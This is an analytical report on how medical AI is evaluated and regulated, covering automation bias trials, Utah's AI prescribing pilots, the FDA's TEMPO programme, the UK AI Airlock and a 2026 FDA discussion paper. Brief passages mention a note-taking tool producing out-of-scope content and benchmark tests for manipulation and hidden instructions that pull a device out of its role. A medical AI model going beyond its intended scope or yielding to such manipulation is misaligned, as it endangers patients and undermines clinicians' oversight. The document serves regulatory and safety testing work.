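A radiologist who sees an AI's answer before reading a scan may catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than people often assume. Suppose an AI misreads 50 of 1,000 scans and a radiologist working alone would misread one in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 10 scans. But if the radiologist sees the AI's answer first and errs as often as the very experienced readers did when the suggestion was wrong, both will be wrong on about 27. At the inexperienced readers' error rate, both would be wrong on 40, and the radiologist would catch only 10 of the AI's 50 mistakes.

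The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in some ways. It did not use a real product, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans. But a system that is wrong once in 200 cases gives its reviewer little reason to stay alert. The review suggests that a language model's fluent, confident wording could make the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial that gave some physicians wrong advice from a language model. Their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower, according to the abstract of KAUST's talk *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026). That abstract compares them with physicians who had no AI, but the trial's own abstract compares them with physicians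 who received correct AI advice. If the trial's abstract is right, some of the 14 points may reflect help they didn't get rather than harm from the wrong advice. The talk also reports that a course in AI literacy raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in another trial, so training is still worthwhile.

In the Nairobi trial, clinicians more often made the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them to be safe and appropriate and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, and the experts thought 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow them were unjustified. Clinicians had to acknowledge the alerts, which made them look at the advice but didn't ensure that they acted on it.

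The Nigerian health workers were also poor at picking out the model's better recommendations. They followed about a third of its recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer to the physician's. If they had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 53%, the share among all the recommendations.

One live trial found no sign that doctors simply adopt what an AI gives them. In Tao and colleagues' *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), some patients talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish those specialists' notes from notes written without the chatbot. This suggests that the specialists did not copy the chatbot's output, but the notes would also look alike if the specialists had ignored it. The trial also doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had been seriously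 wrong.

A maker that relies on human review should therefore have to test the reviewers. For the clinic's potassium agent, testers could mix some wrong orders into a normal morning's work in the practice records system. They would count how many wrong orders the clinician signed and how many correct ones she rejected. A regulator needs both numbers to know how much protection her signature provides.

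### Beside the benchmarks

Bean's team checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted its results. It gave the same three models 236 licensing-exam questions about the conditions in its scenarios. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did.

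Simulated patients did not predict real users' results much better. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. How well it identified conditions in each scenario showed no relationship to how well people did, and the relationship was weak for choosing the level of care. A developer who fixed the failures seen with simulated users could easily have left those of real users unfixed.

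Professionals also fail to get the full benefit of a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians received complete cases, so patients leaving out information can't explain this gap.

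How much a model helps doctors depends partly on the task. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses in one trial but modestly improved their performance on patient care tasks in another. It argues that such a tool's value may depend on how its output fits into a doctor's reasoning during the consultation.

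Benchmarks and trials agree best when both score written work. Benchmarks suggest that a good model will improve a clinician's notes, and in Nairobi one did. But an automated grader can overstate the gain. In the first Penda study, GPT-4.1 graded some of the visits and found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer.

None of these trials can show whether the gap is shrinking with newer models, because none repeats an earlier trial with a 2026 model. Some indirect evidence comes from *KlinikeBench*, where GPT-5.4 reached more correct diagnoses by questioning a simulated patient than from the intake information alone. If it questions real patients equally well, it could recover some of the information that Bean's participants left out. But more than half of the loss in Bean's trial came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition. A model that ended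 with one clear instruction, rather than two or three possibilities, might reduce that later loss, but only a test with people would show whether it did.

### The case for and against requiring trials

*Position* calls for more prospective studies, which follow what happens from when people start using a system, and for policies that reward companies for doing them. Bean's team wants companies and regulators to treat tests with human users as a foundation for evaluating a system before its release.

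The main objection is that trials are too slow. Bean's results appeared in February 2026, nearly 16 months after the last participant had finished. The Nairobi trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results came out in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a lasting estimate of what such tools can do. If every new model needed a trial, patients could be left with an older, worse model while they waited for the results.

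But these experiments took much less time to run than to publish. Bean's team collected its data in under eight weeks, and the Nairobi team enrolled its patients in under three months. A regulator could ask for the results as soon as they were analysed, without waiting for a journal to publish them.

Some of the results will also still apply after the models are replaced, since people will probably go on leaving out symptoms whatever model they talk to. Raman's team proposes a public database of trials, so that a company could look up what researchers already know about how users behave. In the team's staged approach, a company first compares a benchmark's assumptions with the planned use, and runs a trial only for important assumptions that lack good evidence. The team responds to complaints about cost by arguing that checking an assumption early is fairly cheap, and that a simpler evaluation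 is enough if the assumption holds.

In Limbic's trial, the four underlying models, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, varied in quality when used alone but performed similarly inside the clinical layer. Giese suggests that such a result could support a predetermined change control plan, which would let the maker replace the model without a new submission. This is a sensible use of a trial, but the four models were all available at the same time, and a later model may behave in a way that none of them did. Giese also points out that a layer that keeps performance steady may prevent the product from benefiting from a better model.

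The size of trials is a more serious difficulty than their speed. Hospital admissions and deaths are so rare in primary care that detecting a modest effect on them would take more than 100,000 patients, and the Nairobi team decided not to extend its trial. Epocrates, a clinical reference service, concludes that future trials may need to use composite or process measures instead. But in Nairobi, process measures such as the quality of the notes improved without a clear benefit to patients.

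A better choice is an outcome that is common and close to the tool's job. The Stanford trial of a voice assistant for insulin needed only 32 people because it measured how soon they reached the right dose. For a chest-pain app, researchers could measure whether people who needed emergency care sought it, and whether people who didn't need it stayed away. A tool that advises on everything in a general clinic has no single such outcome. Its maker could instead give it to randomly chosen clinicians first, as Penda did in its second study, and keep collecting results.

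A trial requirement could also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because it would apply to companies seeking permission for a medical device, while general chatbots that claim no medical purpose could continue without a trial. Bean's team cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

A basic test with people costs little, however. Bean's 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total. Staff, doctors' time and computing would add much more, but the total would still be far less than the cost of a clinical trial with patients. A company putting a new model into its chest-pain app could run this kind of experiment first, with fresh scenarios and a control group using the old version.

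## Supervised pilots: Utah, the FDA's TEMPO programme and the UK's AI Airlock

In a supervised pilot, a public body waives some ordinary rules and oversees limited real use of a company's product, and the company reports data in return. Patients in a pilot have real illnesses and act on what the product tells them, whereas Bean's participants only imagined that they were ill. Pilots usually have no control group, so they can show what happened to patients but not what would have happened without the product.

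### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement of this kind with Doctronic in October 2025. Doctronic's service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

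The agreement, which the Utah Department of Commerce has published, lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals without the licence a person would need. The licensing division also promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue.

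To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent version. It then asks about side effects, new illnesses, allergies, other medicines and any blood tests she should have had, and decides whether to renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. It must pass complex cases and those with conflicting information to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

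The original agreement had three phases of physician review:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews each one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later made the first phase stricter by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before a group can move on. It also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

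After five months the state published its first figures, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended a renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information, such as a laboratory result) |
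| Passed the case to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI too cautious) |

The physicians therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists physician agreement as a measure but sets no minimum rate, so it doesn't establish whether 91% is a pass. The state did set minimums for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to a comparison of the two pilots by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of that standard, although Legion's narrower list of medicines should make agreement easier.

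In the second phase, the 65 renewals in the top row would have reached the pharmacy before a physician could ask for the missing information, though most might have done no harm. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and said the disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic itself supplied that analysis, using a published rating scale.

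### The medical board's letter

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because that is when someone checks the dose, the side effects, possible interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that check, it wrote, patients could stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years.

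The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day. It noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that they had acted outside a public meeting. The department said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. It described the board's role as advisory and invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The department refused to suspend the pilot, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, but said it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

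That answer deals with the risk to patients in April, provided the physicians reviewed the cases carefully. It is less convincing about the later phases, which the board also objected to, because the pharmacy then receives the prescription before any physician has looked at it.

However, the board may have been comparing the AI with an ideal renewal. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be more thorough than ordinary care. The pilot can't show whether it is, because it doesn't collect the same data on ordinary renewals.

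The board has since set up an AI working group that meets the office regularly and comments on proposals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now also requires applicants to the programme to supply a test version of their product for the office to attack.

### Nolla Health and the outside evaluators

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three pilots that Utah added in October 2026. Only Nolla Health's had begun when the article appeared on 8 October. Its AI treats acne in adults and can write a first prescription, which Doctronic's AI is not allowed to do. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes.

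Nolla's AI uses photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to set questions. It can choose only from a list of skin treatments and may not prescribe pills. The state also excludes people with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. Patients can usually stop using a wrong cream easily, so this is a sensible place to try letting an AI write first prescriptions.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week. In its FAQ, the state describes a stricter general model, in which two independent physicians approve each early prescription. To leave this first stage, a company needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy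 that should halt the process.

Nolla says licensed clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. A regulator would normally want someone with no stake in the product to measure the agreement rate, even if Fadul is a strict reviewer.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether Nolla's product is a medical device that needs FDA review. There is a good case that it is, because the FDA's exemption for decision support excludes software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly, and Nolla's appears to do both. The state says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but that doesn't mean the FDA has reviewed the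 product or decided not to.

Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots. The state's FAQ describes the evaluators only as independent technical auditing firms and academic health organisations. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back. These two health systems may be among the evaluators, but "test tools" could also mean trying out AI in their own hospitals.

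The evaluators examine logs of the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed, and stress-test its safeguards to check the company's claims. New applicants will also have to pass a review by outside evaluators before they start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share data with auditors whom the office has vetted, so that they can validate its statistics. These auditors could find out whether the AI ignored a reported pregnancy, but they couldn't phone the patient to ask whether she had understood the question. A log of decisions also may not record how her skin looked three months later.

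Nolla's agreement also forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim legal liability for harm. Doctronic's agreement preserved patients' legal remedies but had no such ban. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford had criticised Doctronic's agreement for being unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injured patients.

The office is meanwhile drafting permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation of 24 November that defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The draft has separate classes for systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the case. Under this definition, checking a sample of Doctronic's renewals after the pharmacy has them would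 not count as meaningful review, which seems right. The draft appeared less than two months after Nolla's pilot was announced, so evidence about first prescriptions can have had little influence on it.

### How much a clean record can show

Suppose Nolla's first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error. The 3/*n* limit for simulated conversations applies here too. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/*n* for small error rates.

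| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 100,000 cases at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | about 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | about 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 300 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound. But a company that wants to prescribe for a whole state needs to rule out rates that are hard to detect in a few hundred patients.

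By the same calculation, Utah was right to count Doctronic's prescriptions separately for each group of medicines. The original list had about 190 medicines, so the first 250 renewals might have included only ten for blood thinners. Ten renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as about 26% (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such small numbers). With 250 error-free renewals of blood thinners, the upper bound falls to 1.2%.

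Even that could hide a serious weakness. Most people on a blood thinner have had no recent bleeding, and renewing their prescription is easy. If only five of the 250 patients had bled, there would be only five cases to show how the AI handled the patients who most needed a physician. It could get all five right and still miss about 45% of such patients. The state could test the AI on more of these cases, without putting anyone at risk, by adding simulated patients with warning signs.

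The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could be nearly 6% even if they find no serious errors in 100 cases.

Sampling makes rare errors even harder to find. Suppose Doctronic reaches its third phase, renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one serious error each month. Reviewing a random 5% of renewals gives a 46% chance of finding at least one of the year's 12 errors, and reviewing 10% gives a 72% chance. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal some of the others. Reviewing all renewals of the riskiest medicines and a smaller share of the rest would probably be better.

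### Agreement with a physician and the patient's health

Most of Utah's published evidence is about whether physicians agree with the AI. Doctronic's application relied on the same kind of evidence, citing a study co-written by the company's chief executive in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. High agreement is reassuring if the physician has examined the patient independently, but TechTarget reports that physicians in the pilot judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered.

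Suppose a woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and her kidneys have been getting worse without her feeling it. Lisinopril can raise potassium to a dangerous level in people with poor kidney function. The AI asks how she is, she says she feels well, and it recommends a renewal. The physician reads a summary of the exchange and agrees. If neither the AI nor the physician asks for a recent blood test, the pilot records only that the physician agreed with the AI. If she later goes to hospital because of the drug, Doctronic has to report the harm only if it becomes aware of it.

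The physician also sees the AI's recommendation, and the mammogram experiment showed how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence even experienced readers.

Agreement can also be high because most renewals are fine, which is the same problem as with AI graders. If physicians would approve 95 of every 100 requests, a program that approved everything would reach a 95% pass mark. Utah's separate rule about missed hard stops helps, but only for dangers on its list.

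A disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. A physician may ask for a blood test out of habit, and the AI may be right that the patient doesn't need one.

A better check would be for a physician to interview a random sample of patients without seeing what the AI had asked or decided. The state would also need to know whether patients missed fewer doses, and how many had side effects or went to hospital, compared with people who renewed in the usual way. In its spring update the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. In those phases physicians would check renewals only after the pharmacy had them, so the state would relax its supervision before it knew how much patients benefited.

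### TEMPO: the FDA's pilot for chronic conditions

TEMPO stands for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes. The pilot lets a company offer a digital health device to certain patients before the FDA has authorised it. The programme is tied to ACCESS, a payment model in which Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, makes recurring payments for managing a patient's chronic condition.

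The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists four eligible areas:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic risk, such as high blood pressure or prediabetes
- established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, such as diabetes
- chronic muscle and joint pain
- depression and anxiety.

The agency expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each area. Limbic, which makes the therapy agent, is a participant. A clinician must supervise the patient's treatment, and the device must not pose a potential for serious risk, so an app that decides whether chest pain needs an ambulance would be unlikely to be admitted.

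The FDA offers participants enforcement discretion, and agrees with each company which rules it will not enforce. These may include the need for authorisation before sale, as well as the requirements for informed consent and ethics board review that normally protect people in studies of unauthorised devices. The FDA may have good reasons to waive these protections for a low-risk app that a clinician supervises. But a patient might then not know that she is helping to test an unauthorised product, so the agency should at least insist that someone tells her. The discretion applies only to care under ACCESS, and a company still needs authorisation to sell the same device elsewhere for the same purpose.

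There is no standard report for all companies. The FDA asks each candidate to propose its own terms, including:

- performance goals for patients' outcomes, with a plan for the statistical analysis
- a way to collect, monitor and report data on how the device performs in real use
- interim reports, for example every six months, on harms, new risks and progress
- a date for submitting the device for authorisation.

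On paper, this is better evidence than Utah's. A company that writes down its goals and analysis plan beforehand can't choose whichever result looks best at the end. The FDA also expects the company to apply for ordinary authorisation using the data, so reviewers should eventually see the data.

The published terms don't require a control group, however, and the conditions TEMPO covers make one important. People tend to join a programme when their symptoms or readings are unusually bad, and some would improve anyway. If a group's blood pressure usually averages 145 but averages 155 when they enrol, the next reading will probably be near 145 even if the app does nothing. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the app would appear to have lowered their blood pressure by ten points.

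In Limbic's trial, the group given PDF workbooks improved about as much as the group given the app. Data from the app users alone would have made the app look like a success. For TEMPO, the FDA could compare participants with similar ACCESS patients who don't use the device, though random assignment would be more convincing.

### What the AI Airlock found

The UK's AI Airlock is mainly a way for the regulator, the MHRA, to learn. Companies bring it products that are hard to fit into device law, and the MHRA explores the difficulties with the companies and a committee of experts. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the programme chose seven products from 51 applications. Four of the seven were studied only through simulations, in workshops where experts worked through hypothetical situations. Entry to the Airlock therefore doesn't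 mean that patients used the product or that the MHRA approved it.

The AI Airlock's clearest result comes from TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the clinician's notes. The company tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then on real use, with the software running in the background. The Shell, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail, which is meant to stop people from manipulating the software into going beyond its job, made a significant difference in the virtual tests but not in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it.

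The Context Guardrail may still be useful, since a safeguard has no measurable effect when the problem it guards against doesn't occur. But the result shows that a maker can't assume an improvement in adversarial tests will carry over to ordinary work.

Even without an attacker, TORTUS produced content outside its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes when no guardrails were active, and in 20% when they were. This drop seems to conflict with the null result for the Context Guardrail, unless other safeguards produced it. Out-of-scope content could include a suggested diagnosis, which could change the note-taking tool's status under device law.

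In a workshop, Numan raised a related problem with its weight-loss assistant, which combined blood results, a memory of earlier conversations and advice tailored to a condition. Each feature seemed low-risk alone, but participants thought the combination looked like a medical device. A regulator that assessed each new feature separately could miss this.

The MHRA also warns that human oversight may weaken over time. TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use, so roughly one in 90 of the items it counted was wrong. Workshop participants thought that clinicians who saw such consistent results would gradually check them less. This is plausible and fits the experiments on automation bias, but the Airlock did not test it by following clinicians for months and measuring how many errors they caught. The report suggests monitoring how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit.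 Those figures are easy to collect, but clinicians may spend less time because they have become better at the task, so a test with planted errors would be more informative.

A workshop on DeepX AI, a tool for assessing skin lesions, explored whether a predetermined change control plan could deliberately reduce, in stages, the share of the AI's results that clinicians confirm. Utah's pilots already reduce review in stages. If the physicians also become less careful as they get used to the AI, the protection will shrink faster than planned. A high agreement rate at the end of the first phase could mean that the AI is good, that the reviewers have stopped looking closely, or both.

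Some of the experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, though clinicians admitted that their own notes might not meet that standard. The participants preferred a measure that combined how often errors occur with how serious they are. A simple error rate would count a misspelt street name the same as a missing penicillin allergy.

### Control groups, independence and the power to stop

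The three programmes differ most in who checks the company's evidence and what the public body can do with it.

| | Utah's prescribing pilots | TEMPO | AI Airlock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control group | None in the Doctronic agreement | Not required in the published terms | No comparison of patients' health; TORTUS compared notes with and without guardrails |
| Independence | Company physicians can review the AI; state audits, with outside evaluators since October 2026 | Companies collect the data; FDA reviews them | Companies test their own products; MHRA and outside experts interpret the results |
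| Publication | Agreements, some summary figures and an annual report to the legislature | Programme rules public; no published timetable for companies' results | Programme report published, with separate case studies to follow |
| Power to stop | State can end an agreement at any time, for any reason | FDA can resume enforcing the rules | Ordinary device law applies to products in use |

Utah is the most open about its terms, publishing which medicines an AI may prescribe and when a physician must review a prescription. Its results are much less detailed. It gives percentages without the number of cases, so they can't be used in the 3/*n* calculation or any other. The MHRA gives more detail on why products went wrong but reports little about patients' health. TEMPO is the most likely of the three to produce outcome data, if the companies collect them well and the FDA publishes them.

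Utah also has the strongest power to stop a pilot. For pilots like Nolla's, a company must report a severe harm within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. But the state must first learn of the harm. An acne patient will probably notice a burning rash and complain, but a patient whose blood pressure medicine is slowly damaging her kidneys may not notice anything, and her next doctor may not know that an AI renewed the prescription.

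A control group would help to detect such slow harms, and Utah could create one without denying anyone the service for long. It could randomly choose half of new applicants to use the AI immediately and ask the other half to renew in the usual way for three months first. The state could then use pharmacy and hospital records to check which group missed more doses or needed more emergency care. Three months would be too short to detect rare or very slow harms, but the state would get its first direct comparison between the AI and ordinary renewals.

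## The FDA's 2026 proposal to assess AI devices somewhat as doctors are assessed

Utah, TEMPO and the AI Airlock each set terms for a few products at a time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a more general proposal for assessing medical devices that use generative AI. The maker would test its device on a range of clinical skills, check it under real or realistic conditions, and keep checking it after release. Doctors go through a similar sequence of exams, supervised practice and periodic reassessment.

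The idea appears in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance or policy. The FDA states on the paper's web page that it is neither proposing changes to how it regulates these devices nor telling companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

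A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, which could take a while. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, says that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case, and accepted the first predetermined change control plans several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. Reviewers could likewise ask makers that apply in 2027 for some of the evidence described in the new paper.

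### Why compare a device with a doctor

A tester can check an insulin calculator by trying every kind of input it accepts, but can't do that with a device that accepts any sentence a patient might type. According to the trade publication DHInsights, the FDA writes that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. Medical schools and licensing bodies likewise can't examine a young doctor on every patient she will meet, so they test a sample of her skills and then watch her work.

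Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the FDA describing its approach as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Passing would still only allow a device to be sold for a stated use, although the FDA cites researchers who propose an actual licence for medical AI.

The comparison with doctors has limits. Examiners can generalise from a sample of a doctor's skills because people's abilities tend to go together. A doctor who recognises diabetic ketoacidosis will very probably recognise a worsening asthma attack. But in the Mount Sinai audit, ChatGPT Health handled diabetic ketoacidosis far better than worsening asthma. Even allowing for some disagreement among doctors about the asthma case, a device seems to need many more test cases than a doctor does, and good results on them seem to be weaker evidence of how it would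 handle other cases. A supplier can also update a model overnight, which is roughly equivalent to replacing the doctor who was assessed with a different one.

### The risk grid

How much testing a device needs would depend on its place on a grid with two axes. One axis describes how independently a function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's account, lists four positions on it: information that doesn't direct anyone to act, information that does, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis describes how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The FDA's examples include these four functions:

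| Function | How independently it acts | Possible harm from a wrong output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event | Non-directive information | Preventive treatment that the patient misses or doesn't need |
| Tells someone with chest pain whether to seek emergency care | Action-directing information | Death at home from an untreated heart attack, or a needless trip to hospital |
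| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Usually mild side effects, occasionally a serious allergic reaction |
| Starts the orders for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke | Autonomous action | Bleeding in the brain, or permanent disability if a patient who needs the drug doesn't get it |

On this grid, a device that acts alone isn't automatically riskier than one that only gives advice. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA places advice about chest pain or insulin doses high, and advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom. It places the antibiotic prescription below the stroke treatment.

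The FDA would judge how directive a chest-pain app's answer is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that an answer can be directive without words such as "should" or "recommend", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The same answer may also carry more risk if a patient reads it than if a doctor does, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. For advice about seeking care, the FDA counts the harm of sending people who don't need care as well as the harm of not sending people who do, so an app that sent everybody to hospital would not look safe.

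The agency also wants to judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead. An app might begin by explaining to our 58-year-old man what angina is and end by telling him that he can wait until Monday. By then it has moved from giving general information to directing what he does, and a reviewer who read only its first message would misplace it on the grid.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard device makers use to weigh how likely a harm is against how bad it would be. But independence is only a rough stand-in for likelihood. A supervised system that is wrong once in 50 cases, with a supervisor who catches half of its errors, lets through one error in 100 cases. An autonomous system that is wrong once in 10,000 cases would be much safer, yet it would sit further along the independence axis. This may be acceptable if the grid is used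 only to decide how much testing a device needs, because the tests then measure the actual error rate.

The grid doesn't determine whether a product is a device, and for the public this is the proposal's largest gap. If ChatGPT Health is not a device, its place on the grid has no legal effect. Crowell & Moring nevertheless advises companies that think the FDA has no authority over their patient-facing tools to reassess that view. Covington says it is unclear how the grid relates to the existing device Classes I, II and III.

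### Ten things to benchmark

The FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean testing a device without patients. The maker would have to test the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying foundation model. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and each maker would use those that suit its device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
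| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | How soon the device escalates as a case develops, whether it reassures too much, and whether it escalates too rarely or too often |
| Safety | S.2 Staying within scope | Whether manipulation, hidden instructions or a long conversation draw it out of its role; needless refusals also count as failures |
| Safety | S.3 Uncertainty and deferral | Whether it sounds sure of itself when information is disputed or out of date |
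| Clinical proficiency | E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, reasons not to give a treatment, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | E.2 Gathering and analysing information | Whether it asks follow-up questions, considers enough diagnoses and avoids settling on one too early |
| Clinical proficiency | E.3 Calculation and measurement | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
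| Clinical proficiency | E.4 Communication | Wording that suits the reader, empathy, pressure on the patient, automation bias |
| Generalisability | R.1 Robustness | Consistent answers when testers repeat a case, reword it, reorder it or hold a long conversation |
| Generalisability | R.2 Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agents | A.1 Agentic skills | Plans that stay within safety limits, recognition of tool errors, and human approval before irreversible actions |

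This list covers much more than exam questions. S.1 requires multi-turn tests, and measuring the time to escalation would catch the app that told the pregnant woman to go to hospital three replies too late. S.2 covers adversarial tests and long conversations in which a system gradually leaves its role. A.1 would test whether the clinic's potassium agent detects that an order has failed and whether it waits for a clinician's signature.

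The main risk in a product like UpDoc is that what a patient says will be changed before it reaches the rest of the software, and the elements don't obviously include a check for this. E.3 covers implausible values, but a misheard blood glucose reading can be plausible.

The FDA would expect makers to set the cases, scoring and acceptance criteria before testing. It would also expect the people who judge the answers to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. Innolitics reports that this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Under that rule, a company that builds an app on an OpenAI model could not use GPT-4.1, HealthBench's judge, to judge the app's answers.

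The FDA also acknowledges that public benchmarks can be contaminated, saturated or unrepresentative. According to WSGR, a law firm, the agency asks whether qualified third parties could keep test data secret, run parts of the tests or supply expert judges. It also asks how makers should allow for differences between simulated patients and real ones. A secret test that every maker had to use would come close to what Obermeyer proposed to Congress. It would also let reviewers compare products' scores, which they can't do if every company writes its own test.

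### Five ways to confirm the result with clinical evidence

A device that did well on the benchmarks would then go through clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods and says that a prospective study might not always be necessary. Innolitics lists the methods in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. Each would have a different weakness for a chest-pain app.

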